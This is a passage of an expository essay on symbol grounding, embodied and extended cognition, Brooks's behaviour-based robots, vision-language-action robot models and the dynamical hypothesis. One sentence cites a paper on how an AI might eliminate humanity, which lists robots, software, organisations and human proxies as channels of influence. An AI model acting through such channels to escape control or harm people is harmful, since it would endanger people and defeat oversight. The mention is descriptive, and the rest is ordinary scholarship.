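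The figures make Harnad's proposal more plausible, since nobody would need to see a zebra, let alone an electron, to learn the word. They do not show that the senses could supply the few hundred words needed to define the rest. A smallest set is calculated from the way definitions link words, and many of its words do not name things one can point to. Those from the dictionary's densely interconnected core are words that children learn early and adults use often, but they are less concrete than other core words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people can learn some less tangible words from examples too. "Schadenfreude" means glee at another's misfortune, and someone can learn "glee" by seeing people who look gleeful and have reason to be. "Misfortune" would be harder to learn this way, and they think people more likely learn it through definitions.

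### Robots that agree on words

The Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels studied how a group of robots could develop shared, grounded words without a teacher. In his Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999, software agents took turns controlling pairs of movable cameras that faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. In each round, one agent chose a shape and looked for a feature that set it apart from the rest, such as being larger or on the left. It then produced its word for that feature, inventing one if necessary, and the other agent had to guess the shape. After a correct guess, both agents strengthened their link between the word and the feature and weakened competing links. After a wrong guess, the first agent pointed out the shape, and the second tried to work out what the word could have meant.

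The agents started without a vocabulary and settled on a largely shared one over many rounds. Their words depended on what the cameras recorded and on whether other agents understood the words. In a 2008 chapter, Steels claimed that the symbol grounding problem "has been solved".

In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions and set a stricter standard. A system could have its own abilities to compute, perceive and act, but it could not start with meanings built in or receive them from outside. They concluded that every proposal they examined failed to meet this standard. Harnad's network, for example, can learn "horse" only if someone tells it which icons show horses, and that person already has the concept. One could raise a similar objection to Steels's work, because although his agents invented their own words, he chose the features they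 could detect, the rules of the game and what counted as success.

Taddeo and Floridi's standard identifies meanings that a robot has borrowed from people, but human beings may not meet it either. Children learn words from adults who already know them. Harnad also suggests that some meanings are innate, as when the sight of a snake frightens a monkey. If teaching and innate responses disqualify a robot, they seem to disqualify people as well. Taddeo and Floridi's defenders could answer that evolution, unlike an engineer, had no meanings in mind to pass on. That is true, but this reply works only if the origin of a robot's responses matters more than what the robot can now do, which needs a separate argument.

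### What the arguments assume about understanding

The arguments of Searle and Harnad together show that shapes and rules do not determine what a system's symbols are about. A program that plans how to stack blocks could also plan how to stack crates in a warehouse, or plan moves in a paper game, without any change to its code, so what its symbols refer to depends on something outside the program. Newell and Simon could accept this, because they made designation depend on the system's access to the object. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks the right program is enough for a mind wherever it runs.

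Searle's conclusion that the room does not understand depends on the assumption that understanding is conscious. Harnad explains that normally nobody can check whether another being has a mind, but if the program is all that matters, Searle can run it himself and notice whether he understands. This works only if he would notice understanding. Someone could say that he understands Chinese unconsciously, as people sometimes dial a number that they cannot recall. Harnad answers that such lapses make sense only briefly and in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that a lifetime of letters in Chinese would be nothing like them. He is probably right about the ordinary use of the word "understand", but a functionalist who wants to revise that use need not accept his answer.

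Harnad assumes that abilities are the best possible evidence of understanding. To pass his "Total Turing Test", a robot must be able to do everything a person can do, with objects as well as with words, so that nobody could tell them apart. He claims that we have no better evidence about one another, though he does not say that passing guarantees subjective meaning. Searle agrees that we would credit such a robot with a mind, but says that once we learned it was running a program, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

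*Codes, communication and cognition* (2019) describes symbol grounding as easy in principle and the question of why organisms feel, rather than merely act, as notoriously hard. If understanding requires feeling, a robot with grounded symbols might still not understand, and no improvement in its senses would settle whether it did. If understanding is instead the ability to deal with the things one talks about, the robot would understand, and its body would have helped it do so.

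## What it means to say that cognition is embodied

Searle and Harnad disagreed about what a camera and arms would add to a program, but both were asking whether a body could help symbols to mean something. Advocates of embodied cognition make wider claims about the body, and one can accept some of them and reject others. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, found it difficult to say anything definite about the programme beyond its emphasis on the body's role in thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in November 2026, describes the field's shared idea as being that the body, or its interactions with the environment, "constitute or contribute to cognition". Much of the dispute is about whether the body is part of cognition or only contributes to it, which is a much weaker relation.

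### Four views of a long division

Suppose a woman divides 1,288 by 7 on paper. Seven goes into 12 once, so she writes 1 at the top, subtracts 7, writes 5 and brings down the next digit to make 58. Seven goes into 58 eight times with 2 left over. She brings down the last digit to make 28, which is four sevens, so the answer is 184. She never has to keep more than a few digits in her head.

According to the view of the mind behind symbolic AI, when a woman works out a division problem on paper, her brain does the dividing, her eyes bring it input, and her hand records the output. Four other views, which philosophers often group as "4E cognition", give a larger role to what happens outside her brain.

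| View | General claim | What it says about the division |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Thinking depends causally on the surroundings | The paper spares her memory, but all the thinking happens in her |
| Extended | Tools and surroundings can be part of thinking | The digits on the paper are part of her thinking, as remembered digits would be |
| Embodied | The body beyond the brain shapes thinking or is part of it | If she counts on her fingers, they help to do the arithmetic |
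| Enactive | Thinking arises in a living or acting body's dealings with its surroundings | Her arithmetic is the practised activity of writing, looking and writing again |

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes weak and strong forms of the embodied view. Weak embodiment is the view that brain areas for sensing and moving take part in higher thinking. For example, the areas that control a person's fingers might help her count even if she kept her hands still. Thinking would then involve unexpected parts of the brain but still happen entirely within it. Strong embodiment is the view that parts of the body outside the brain belong to the process, so the fingers themselves would be part of the counting process.

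### Causes and constituents

The embedded and extended views make the same predictions about the woman's behavior, including that she will be slower without paper. They disagree about whether the paper is only a cause of her thinking or also a constituent of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hot oven and baking powder both cause a scone to rise, but only the baking powder is a constituent of the scone.

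A constituent can therefore also be a cause, and a defender of the extended view does not have to deny that the paper affects the brain. Taking something away to see whether thinking suffers does not show whether it is a constituent or only a cause. Nobody could think without oxygen, yet oxygen is not part of anyone's thoughts. If people reasoned worse with their hands tied, that would show that hands matter to reasoning, which both sides could accept.

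According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a feature constitutes a process only if the process could not occur without it in any possible world. By a similar standard, a car needs a motor to be a car, but it doesn't need fuel, because a car with an empty tank is still a car. However, something can be part of a process and still fail this test. Paper would fail it for long division because some people can do the division in their heads, and baking powder would fail it for scones because a baker can make them rise with something else.

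The claim that the body is partly constitutive of cognition can therefore be modest or strong. On the modest version, a bodily process is part of a particular episode of thinking. On the strong version, no thinking of that kind could happen without a body, or without a certain sort of body. Evidence that people use their fingers to count could support the modest version without supporting the strong one.

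### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for the modest claim concerns tools. *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they use it to solve the problem as well as to carry out a solution.

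Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They saw no good reason to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking but not the button's, since the only difference is whether the work happens inside or outside the skull. They concluded that anything in the world that does a job we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head is part of the cognitive process, a claim known as the parity principle.

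Clark and Chalmers applied the same reasoning to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, just as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes to the same street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he also had the belief before he looked, and that the notebook holds it. On their view, a twin with a brain and body identical to Otto's who had written "51st Street" by mistake would believe something different and walk to the wrong street.

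Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this condition was necessary. They did not claim that every useful object is part of the mind, and a guidebook that Otto consulted once would not qualify.

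### The coupling objection

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that two things can be coupled, meaning that they interact closely, without one being part of the other. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls but is not part of the muscle. The paper opens with a joke about this mistake, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy and accuse many advocates of the extended mind of committing it.

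Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa that he had never claimed that pencils think. He compared a pencil to a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, which does not itself think that it sees a spiral but is part of a system that does. He and Chalmers had asked when an object becomes part of a cognitive system, and they answered with the conditions they set for Otto's notebook.

This deals with the joke but does not give Adams and Aizawa what they want, which is an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose two requirements. A cognitive process must involve representations that, unlike the English words in Otto's notebook, do not get their meaning from convention. It must also be the right kind of causal process. Psychologists have found laws of memory formation and recall that hold for brains, but notebooks, slide rules and DVD players have no such laws in common.

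Clark challenged the requirement about meaning by imagining Martians whose brains store exact pictures of pages they have seen, so that they can read them later. The words in those pictures have their meaning by convention, but we would surely count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory. If so, a whole system may need meaning of its own without every part needing it, and the notebook could be a part that doesn't.

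The requirement about causal processes is harder to meet, because Otto's notebook does not forget gradually or improve with rehearsal. Whether that matters depends on how finely one describes the causal role that makes something a memory. The notebook fills the role if it is to store information and make it available to guide action. It does not if the role includes the human pattern of learning and forgetting, but then a Martian who never forgot anything would have no memory either. That would be an odd conclusion, so the coarser description seems better for deciding what has a memory at all, though the finer one may still be better for explaining how human memory works.

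Robert Rupert, another critic, thinks that the embedded view explains everything the extended view does with less upheaval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the notebook to an axe, which does not become part of the person who chops down a tree with it. Clark replies that the brain assembles whatever system will do the work, wherever its parts are located. Neither argument settles the matter, because both men expect Otto to reach the museum with his notebook and get lost without it. Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone proves nothing. The case for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind depends on parity of function, and therefore on functionalism.

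### Three theses and symbolic AI

Lawrence Shapiro sorts the claims of embodied cognition into three theses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Conceptualization, Replacement and Constitution. Conceptualization is the claim that a creature's body limits the concepts it can acquire. Horses, for example, see almost all the way around themselves, so a horse that could think about directions might not have quite our concept of "behind". Replacement is the claim that cognitive science should replace computation and representation with other ideas when explaining thought. Constitution is the claim that the body, and perhaps some of the world, is part of the cognitive system.

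Someone could accept only Conceptualization, holding that the brain computes with symbols but that the body determines which symbols it can acquire. Someone else could accept only Replacement, describing the brain with equations that contain no symbols while denying that anything outside the brain thinks. Clark's defence of the notebook supports Constitution without Replacement, since he is willing to describe Otto and the notebook as carrying out a computation together, and it doesn't need Conceptualization either. Shapiro points out that this sort of argument fits poorly with the rest of embodied cognition, because it works only if the function matters and the particular body does not.

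The three theses therefore threaten symbolic AI to very different degrees. A symbolic theorist can accept Constitution in its modest form without changing anything. The woman doing long division is matching and rewriting marks according to rules, and a physical symbol system that includes the paper is still a physical symbol system. Herbert Simon himself once compared searching one's memory to searching the outside world. Clark and Chalmers liked that he treated the two alike, but suspected that he made the mind too small by counting memory as an outside resource and only the processes that use it as part of the mind.

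If the conceptualization hypothesis is true, defenders of symbolic AI would have to concede that a program without a human body might never acquire some human concepts, however many rules its builders wrote. The builders could respond by giving the program a suitable body and keeping the symbols, which is roughly what the robot reply to Searle proposed. The hypothesis that intelligence requires a symbol system would survive, but builders could no longer hope to create a humanlike mind without considering the body.

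Replacement directly threatens Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system is necessary for intelligence. If human thinking, including planning and arithmetic, does not work by manipulating representations, then people are intelligent without being physical symbol systems, and the claim is false. Such a system could still be sufficient for intelligence, since a machine might reach the same results by another route. To refute sufficiency, a critic needs the stronger constitutive claim that no intelligence is possible without a living body or something else that a symbol system lacks.

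"Strong embodiment" can refer to different theses. The encyclopedia uses it for a version of Constitution. The chapter by Kagan and Lassiter (2026), in *Strong Embodiment*, uses it for a view that also rejects mental representations and locates the information used in thinking in the world around us. A symbolic theorist could accept the encyclopedia's version but not Kagan and Lassiter's.

### What counts as a body

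All of these claims leave open what a body is, and writers in 2026 answer in at least three ways. The most demanding answer is that a body must be alive, with needs and feelings. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists biological and affective embodiment among the requirements of general intelligence and calls current language models disembodied. It says that attaching a language model to a robot does not fix this. Such a robot gets most of its grasp of "cup" or "gently" from text and pictures on the internet and adds movement afterwards, while a child starts with movement. That is a fair description of the order in which the robot learns, but a further argument is needed to show that the order matters once the robot can handle cups gently.

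A different answer requires only physical equipment. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the term only to agents with physical bodies, such as robot arms and driverless vehicles, and excludes simulations, though it notes that other writers include them. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a physical agent must use feedback from the effects of its actions to adjust what it does next. By that standard, connecting the blocks planner to an arm would not be enough if the arm carried out the plan without checking whether the block had slipped.

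Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, also define embodiment as presence in physical space. They consider the objection that every program has a body because it runs on a computer, and answer that a computer's physical form does not influence its computations. But a computer that overheats may stop computing, so a better answer is that the machine's casing usually plays no part in what the program senses or does. Their main argument is that an agent could learn causes and pursue goals in a purely digital environment that responds consistently to its actions. Such an agent would have grounded symbols and, on their definition of intelligence, be intelligent without a body.

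Others define a body by what it does for the agent, so simulated bodies can count. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) treats a body as the means by which an agent perceives and acts in a real or virtual environment, and says that a coding agent has no body. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) gives a more exact criterion. A virtual body counts if its position, energy or shape limits what the agent can do and carries forward the consequences of the agent's actions. An animated face on a chatbot or a toy that only speaks the chatbot's words does not count.

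None of these positions counts a software agent as embodied merely because it affects the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a robotic body as one of several ways a system can exert influence, alongside software, organisations and people who act on its behalf. An agent that orders a delivery, for example, has physical effects through the van driver's body rather than its own.

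However, the definition by function has trouble excluding all software. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* argues that an agent that only keeps notes about its past conversations has no body, because the notes do not limit its perception and action. But if a coding agent deletes a program it uses to read files, it can no longer see what it could see before, and it has to work under that limit until it repairs the damage. Its workspace then meets much of the criterion for a virtual body, although the workspace has no shape and takes up no space, even in a simulation.

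## Acting without a central model of the world

Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS, was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera on top. The Stanford Research Institute worked on it from 1966 to 1972. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot's world as half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks. The builders painted the blocks so that the camera could pick out their edges, and used dark baseboards to help the robot correct its estimate of its position.

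Shakey worked in a fixed order. A separate computer analysed the camera's picture and added what it found to a list of logical statements, such as inroom(o1, r2) for a box in the second room. STRIPS used the list to find a plan, and the robot carried it out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who became the best-known opponent of this approach, calls it the sense-model-plan-act framework in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was still that a mobile robot needs separate systems for sensing, planning and execution.

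A robot that works in this order plans for the room as it was when the camera last recorded it. If modelling and planning take a minute and something relevant moves every ten seconds, each plan is out of date before the robot acts on it. Shakey's builders knew that plans go wrong, so they wrote a program called PLANEX, which monitored each plan as the robot carried it out and replanned from the point of failure. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot detected the change only if the block mattered to its task. Replanning can handle an occasional change like this, but it cannot keep up with people moving constantly through a corridor.

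Faster computers would shorten the delay, but they would not help if the model was wrong. In the early 1980s the US Defense Department paid for a vehicle meant to follow a paved road by building a three-dimensional model of it and planning a path. Brooks reports that the models were often ludicrously wrong. Two teams then got vehicles to follow roads without a three-dimensional model, by finding the road in each picture and steering to stay on it.

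### Avoid, wander, explore

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the robot's control system by activity. He first built and debugged a complete controller that only kept the robot from touching things, and then left it unaltered. He added a second layer that made the robot wander and began work on a third to make it explore. He called this the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

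Each layer consists of small modules that send one another short messages along fixed connections. A higher layer can *inhibit* a module's output, blocking its messages for a set time. It can also *suppress* a module's input, replacing the usual message with its own. The lower layer keeps running and receives no signal that the higher layer has interfered.

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes.

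| Layer | What it reads | What it does | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Sonar distances | Halts if something is dead ahead, and moves away from anything close | Nothing |
| Wander | The avoid layer's total "push" from nearby objects | Picks a random heading about every ten seconds and bends it away from obstacles | Replaces the avoid layer's command to move away |
| Explore | Whether the robot is idle, how far its wheels have taken it, and where there is open space | Chooses a distant spot and heads for it | Blocks random headings while it looks, then replaces them with its own |

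The avoid layer calculates the push by treating every echo as a force away from the object, weaker at greater distances, and adding the forces together. Suppose the explore layer is sending headings towards the far end of the room when someone steps into the robot's path. The explore layer keeps sending the same headings, but the wander layer combines each one with the push from the person, so the robot curves around them. If the person ends up directly in front, the avoid layer, which has no information about any destination, halts the robot.

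With only the avoid layer running, Allen found an empty space and stayed there until someone came near, and two people could herd it through doorways. With all three layers, a sonar error sometimes led it to choose a goal beyond a wall. It then stopped where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall. After a few idle seconds the explore layer chose another goal, so the program never had to detect that the first was unreachable. Allen ran for some hours without a collision, although the people around it were careful to move slowly.

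### Herbert collects a can

Herbert, which Jon Connell programmed in the same laboratory in the late 1980s, fetched drinks cans. Its modules exchanged no messages with one another, and none of them stored anything for more than three seconds. Brooks describes how it still managed the job:

1. Infrared sensors kept Herbert moving along walls and through doorways while a laser scanner searched for can-like shapes.
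2. When the scanner found one, it steered the robot until the arm was in front of the can.
3. The arm's modules monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to move.
4. Sensors on the arm located the can and guided the hand until it had a finger on either side.
5. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
6. Once the hand had closed, the arm drew back.
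7. The gap between the fingers determined which navigation rules applied. With a can in its hand, Herbert followed rules that took it back to where it started.

The arm responded to the wheels stopping, without any message that a can was ready, and the open fingers served as Herbert's memory that it was carrying something. This made Herbert flexible enough to take home a can that a person put in its hand, just as if it had found the can itself. But the hand closed on whatever broke the beam, so it would presumably have treated a pen the same way. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated reliably for many hours, but it completed the whole task only in a single closing demonstration.

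In another 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation", Brooks concluded from his robots that explicit models get in the way of very simple intelligence, and that it is "better to use the world as its own model". He also hypothesized that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system. Herbert supports the conclusion, because any stored position for the can would have needed correcting whenever the can or the robot moved, but it supports the hypothesis only if most of intelligence is like fetching cans.

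Brooks argued that perception and movement in a changing world must be the harder part of intelligence, and the basis of the rest, because they took far longer to evolve than the abilities people usually call intelligent. Hans Moravec, whose wheeled cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs in 1979, made a similar observation in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill in perceiving and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The observation was accurate when he made it, and the evolutionary explanation is plausible. However, evolutionary time is a loose measure of difficulty, since reasoning may have evolved late because it gave earlier animals no advantage.

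### Things that are not there

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but saw a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. Herbert could use the world as its own model because the can was in front of it. Someone who buys milk today because the shop will be shut tomorrow is responding to something that hasn't happened yet. Kirsh argued that such behaviour depends on representing what the senses cannot currently supply.

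Brooks had partly allowed for this. He said he rejected symbolic AI's representations, the explicit data structures that its programs manipulate, but accepted partial models built for particular tasks. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, from his laboratory, wandered around offices and recorded landmarks such as walls and corridors as linked nodes in a network. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated the landmark's node, and activation spreading through the network directed the robot's turns. No central program read the map, but the nodes were representations in the usual sense, because they stood for places out of sight and the robot used them to get there. Toto therefore supports Kirsh's point about navigation. It could represent only places it had already visited.

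Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (1993) went further and argued that Brooks's robots were physical symbol systems after all, because their sensors turn features of the world into internal patterns that determine what the robots do. This is partly right, since Allen's sonar module produced a small map of surrounding obstacles. By Newell and Simon's definition, the map designated the obstacles because they affected the robot's behaviour through it. But Newell and Simon also required a symbol system to be able to build and alter expressions without restriction. Brooks says that his architecture makes such structures very hard to implement, and that its messages are small numbers with no fixed meaning. Vera and Simon can count Allen as a symbol system only by dropping the requirement that made the physical symbol system hypothesis informative. Without it, almost any device that responds to a sensor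 would qualify.

Dreyfus's objection that such robots respond only to a fixed set of features fits Herbert well. In 2007 he wrote that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", and Connell had decided in advance that can shapes, stopped wheels and a broken beam were the features that mattered. The robots show that a machine can act sensibly without searching its beliefs for the relevant ones, but somebody has to choose its sensors and responses well.

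### From insects to Cog

Brooks thought his approach could be extended to all of human intelligence. He rejected hybrid designs, which put a symbolic planner on top of reactive layers, because he thought they only postponed the planner's limitations. By his account, his group's humanoid robot, Cog, was begun in 1992. Cog had a head, a torso and arms but no legs, and was meant to acquire abilities by interacting with people, somewhat as an infant does. Over about a decade it learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things, turn a crank and discover objects by poking them, but it did not develop anything like a child's understanding. Dreyfus wrote that it had failed to achieve any of its goals. The robot was later placed in a museum.

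One humanoid built with 1990s computers cannot refute the idea that intelligence grows out of bodily skill, but it does count against the expectation that adding more behaviours would be enough. Meanwhile, *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which complete agents could work more cheaply. Today's coding agents work in such environments.

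Brooks's approach had its greatest success in a household appliance, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which his company iRobot began selling in 2002. Early models covered a floor without a map, by bouncing off obstacles, following walls and spiralling, and these reactive robots sold in the millions. In 2015 the company added a camera and mapping to its most expensive model, which made it more efficient because it could clean in rows and return to where it had left off.

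### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Since 2023, many researchers have controlled robots with vision-language-action models. Developers start with a language model that also accepts images, trained on text and images from the web. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, most of them made by people steering the robots remotely.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), a model that controls a robot, divides the camera's current picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the pieces of an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", into lists of numbers. From these lists it predicts eight numbers, in the way that a language model predicts the next word. One indicates whether the task is finished, three specify how far to move the hand in each direction, three how to rotate it, and one how far to open or close the gripper. The robot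 makes that small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats up to a few times a second. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, instead starts with random numbers and refines them in stages into a sequence of 50 movements.

RT-2's robot data consisted of about 130,000 recordings of 13 robots that people guided through kitchen tasks over 17 months. π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data. On objects, backgrounds and surroundings missing from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which did not build on a large web-trained model. RT-2 could pick out a rock as a makeshift hammer, though its robot data contained no such example. It learned no new movements from the web and could only combine the recorded ones in new ways.

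Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5 (2025), on chores such as putting dishes in a sink in homes that were new to it. After training on data from about 100 other homes, it did about as well in new rooms as a model trained in those rooms. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania independently ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in their own laboratory, and it succeeded in 20 to 50% of simple tasks without further training. It sometimes froze partway through, which the researchers attributed partly to its lack of memory.

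These results support Brooks's conclusion about models. RT-2 and π0 have no map or list of facts, and each movement depends on a fresh picture, so they use the world as its own model almost as strictly as Herbert did. The freezing is the limitation Kirsh predicted. A robot with no record of what it has just done cannot tell by looking at a closed drawer whether it has already put the spoon inside. Physical Intelligence has since given its robots a memory that includes written notes of the steps they have completed.

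Other parts of Brooks's case look weaker. He wanted intelligence built from the bottom up, with no central control, but these robots run nearly everything through one large network that learned language before movement. π0.5 first puts the next step into words, such as "pick up the plate", and then works out the movements. The humanoid company Figure uses a large, slow model to interpret the scene and a small, fast one to move the joints. Such designs are close to the hybrid Brooks dismissed, except that the upper part is learned instead of hand-written. He also doubted in 1991 that computer vision would ever supply adequate models of complex scenes. Waymo's robotaxis now carry passengers through cities without a driver, using detailed models of the surrounding streets that they update many times a second.

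It is less clear whether vision-language-action models support Brooks's hypothesis about representation. As he recommended, their designers did not choose a set of inner representations. But the networks compute with learned codes for pieces of words and pictures, and Brooks now describes a language model's codes as, in one sense, "proto-symbols" whose use depends on how they compare with one another.

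### The missing sense of touch

In September 2025 Brooks argued from the history of machine learning that humanoid robots would not soon learn dexterity. He wrote that systems that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text relied on methods people had already developed for recording sounds, pictures and words and reproducing them for others, rather than starting from raw signals. No comparable technology exists for touch, so the recordings that companies use to train humanoids mostly leave it out.

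The gap matters because human hands depend on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A video would record the positions of her hands but not how hard she pressed. People who steer robots remotely also get little force feedback. Brooks therefore criticised Figure and Tesla for planning to train humanoids mainly on video, and predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called it "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

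One reader of Brooks's essay objected that language models had also seemed to lack the right data, since they had only words and no experience of what words refer to. The challenge is fair, because Brooks had argued in 1991 that a system without a body could not begin to acquire knowledge. However, text contains everything a human reader would be given, whereas a silent film of someone opening a jar omits most of what that person felt. Another reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she manages tasks differently, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag they cannot see into.

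Tests support Brooks on tasks that depend on contact. ForceVLA (2025) added readings from a force sensor to a model based on π0, and average success on tasks such as inserting plugs rose by about 23 percentage points. Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticised, presented a humanoid with pressure sensors in its fingertips a month after his essay. In January 2026 it showed the robot picking out single pills and dispensing a measured amount from a syringe, though a company's film is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail.

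Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen chores that an eight-year-old can do, and Brooks cited them as beyond current robots. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and cameras, but no sense of touch, had washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and used a key. The company had trained its model on a few hours of new recordings for each task, and the robot succeeded in roughly half of its attempts. This result is harder for Brooks to explain, because it shows that vision can make up for more of the missing touch than he allowed, at least when the robot can see what it is holding and can try again.

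## Cognition as a dynamical system

Brooks built robots without a central model of the world, but he still described them as modules that send one another messages. In the 1990s, other critics of symbolic AI wanted to describe thinking the way physicists describe a swinging pendulum, with equations for how a system changes over time. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1998) summed up their view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and offered it as an empirical rival to the hypothesis that cognitive agents are computers. The dynamical hypothesis is the most developed attempt at what Shapiro calls Replacement, the project of explaining thought without computation and representation.

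A pendulum's *state* at any moment consists of its angle and its velocity. Predicting its motion requires both, because the angle alone does not show which way it is swinging. The series of states it passes through is its *trajectory*. Friction eventually brings it to rest, hanging straight down. That resting state is an *attractor*, meaning a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system approaches from nearby and returns to after a small push. Two systems are *coupled* when the state of each affects how the other changes. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam always ended up swinging in opposite directions, because each clock slightly shook the beam.

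In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, the computer scientist Randall Beer (2003) points out that a Turing machine also fits the general definition of a dynamical system, since it has states and a rule for how they change. The disputed claim is therefore the narrower one that cognition consists of continuously changing quantities and is explained by how they affect one another, not by what they stand for.

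### Two governors for a steam engine

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), van Gelder answered people who accepted the computational view because they could not imagine an alternative. His example was a steam engine that drives factory machinery. Its flywheel has to turn at a constant speed, although the steam pressure and the workload keep changing. A device could control the throttle valve, which lets in the steam, by repeating these steps:

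1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two match, go back to step 1.
4. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the valve.
5. Turn the valve by that amount and go back to step 1.

James Watt's governor, from the late 1780s, does the same job without measuring or calculating anything. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. This equation describes the arms:

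d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

| Term | Meaning of the letters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| d²θ/dt² | θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle | The acceleration of the arms, which the other terms add up to |
| (nω)² cos θ sin θ | ω is the engine's speed and n the gearing, so nω is the spindle's speed | Throws the arms outwards |
| −(g/l) sin θ | g is the strength of gravity and l the length of the arms | Pulls the arms down |
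| −r(dθ/dt) | r is the friction at the hinges and dθ/dt the speed at which the arms are rising or falling | Slows the arms, whichever way they are moving |

The arms settle where the first two effects balance, at the angle whose cosine is g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long hang straight down until the spindle turns about 42 times a minute. They settle at 44 degrees when it turns 50 times a minute, and at 60 degrees when it turns 60 times.

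The engine has its own equation, in which its speed changes according to the valve setting and therefore θ. Each equation contains a quantity that the other governs, so the engine and the arms are coupled. With too little friction, the arms overshoot, the valve overcorrects, and the engine alternately speeds up and slows down. In 1868, James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which such governors settle down. These conditions depend on the engine and the governor together, so he could not have found them by studying the arms alone.

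Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor contains no representations and carries out no computation. He knew that most people would say the arm angle represents the engine's speed, but he gave several reasons against this. An engineer can explain the governor completely without the idea of representation. The angle matches the speed only after the governor has settled, because the arms take time to move. The speed and the angle also change each other at the same time, a relation he thought too close to be described as one standing for the other. He suggested that minds may be more like Watt's governor than like the device that works in steps.

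The example answers those who could not imagine an alternative, but it gives no reason to think that people work like the governor. Steam engines do not think, and electronic governors now control them well by measuring and correcting in steps. Evidence that cognition works like Watt's governor had to come from living creatures.

### Two wagging fingers

In experiments published in the early 1980s, the psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to move both index fingers from side to side at the same pace. Most people can easily do this in two ways. The fingers can mirror each other, moving inwards and then outwards together, or move in parallel like windscreen wipers. People who began in parallel and gradually sped up switched abruptly to the mirror pattern without meaning to. Those who began with the mirror pattern kept it at every speed.

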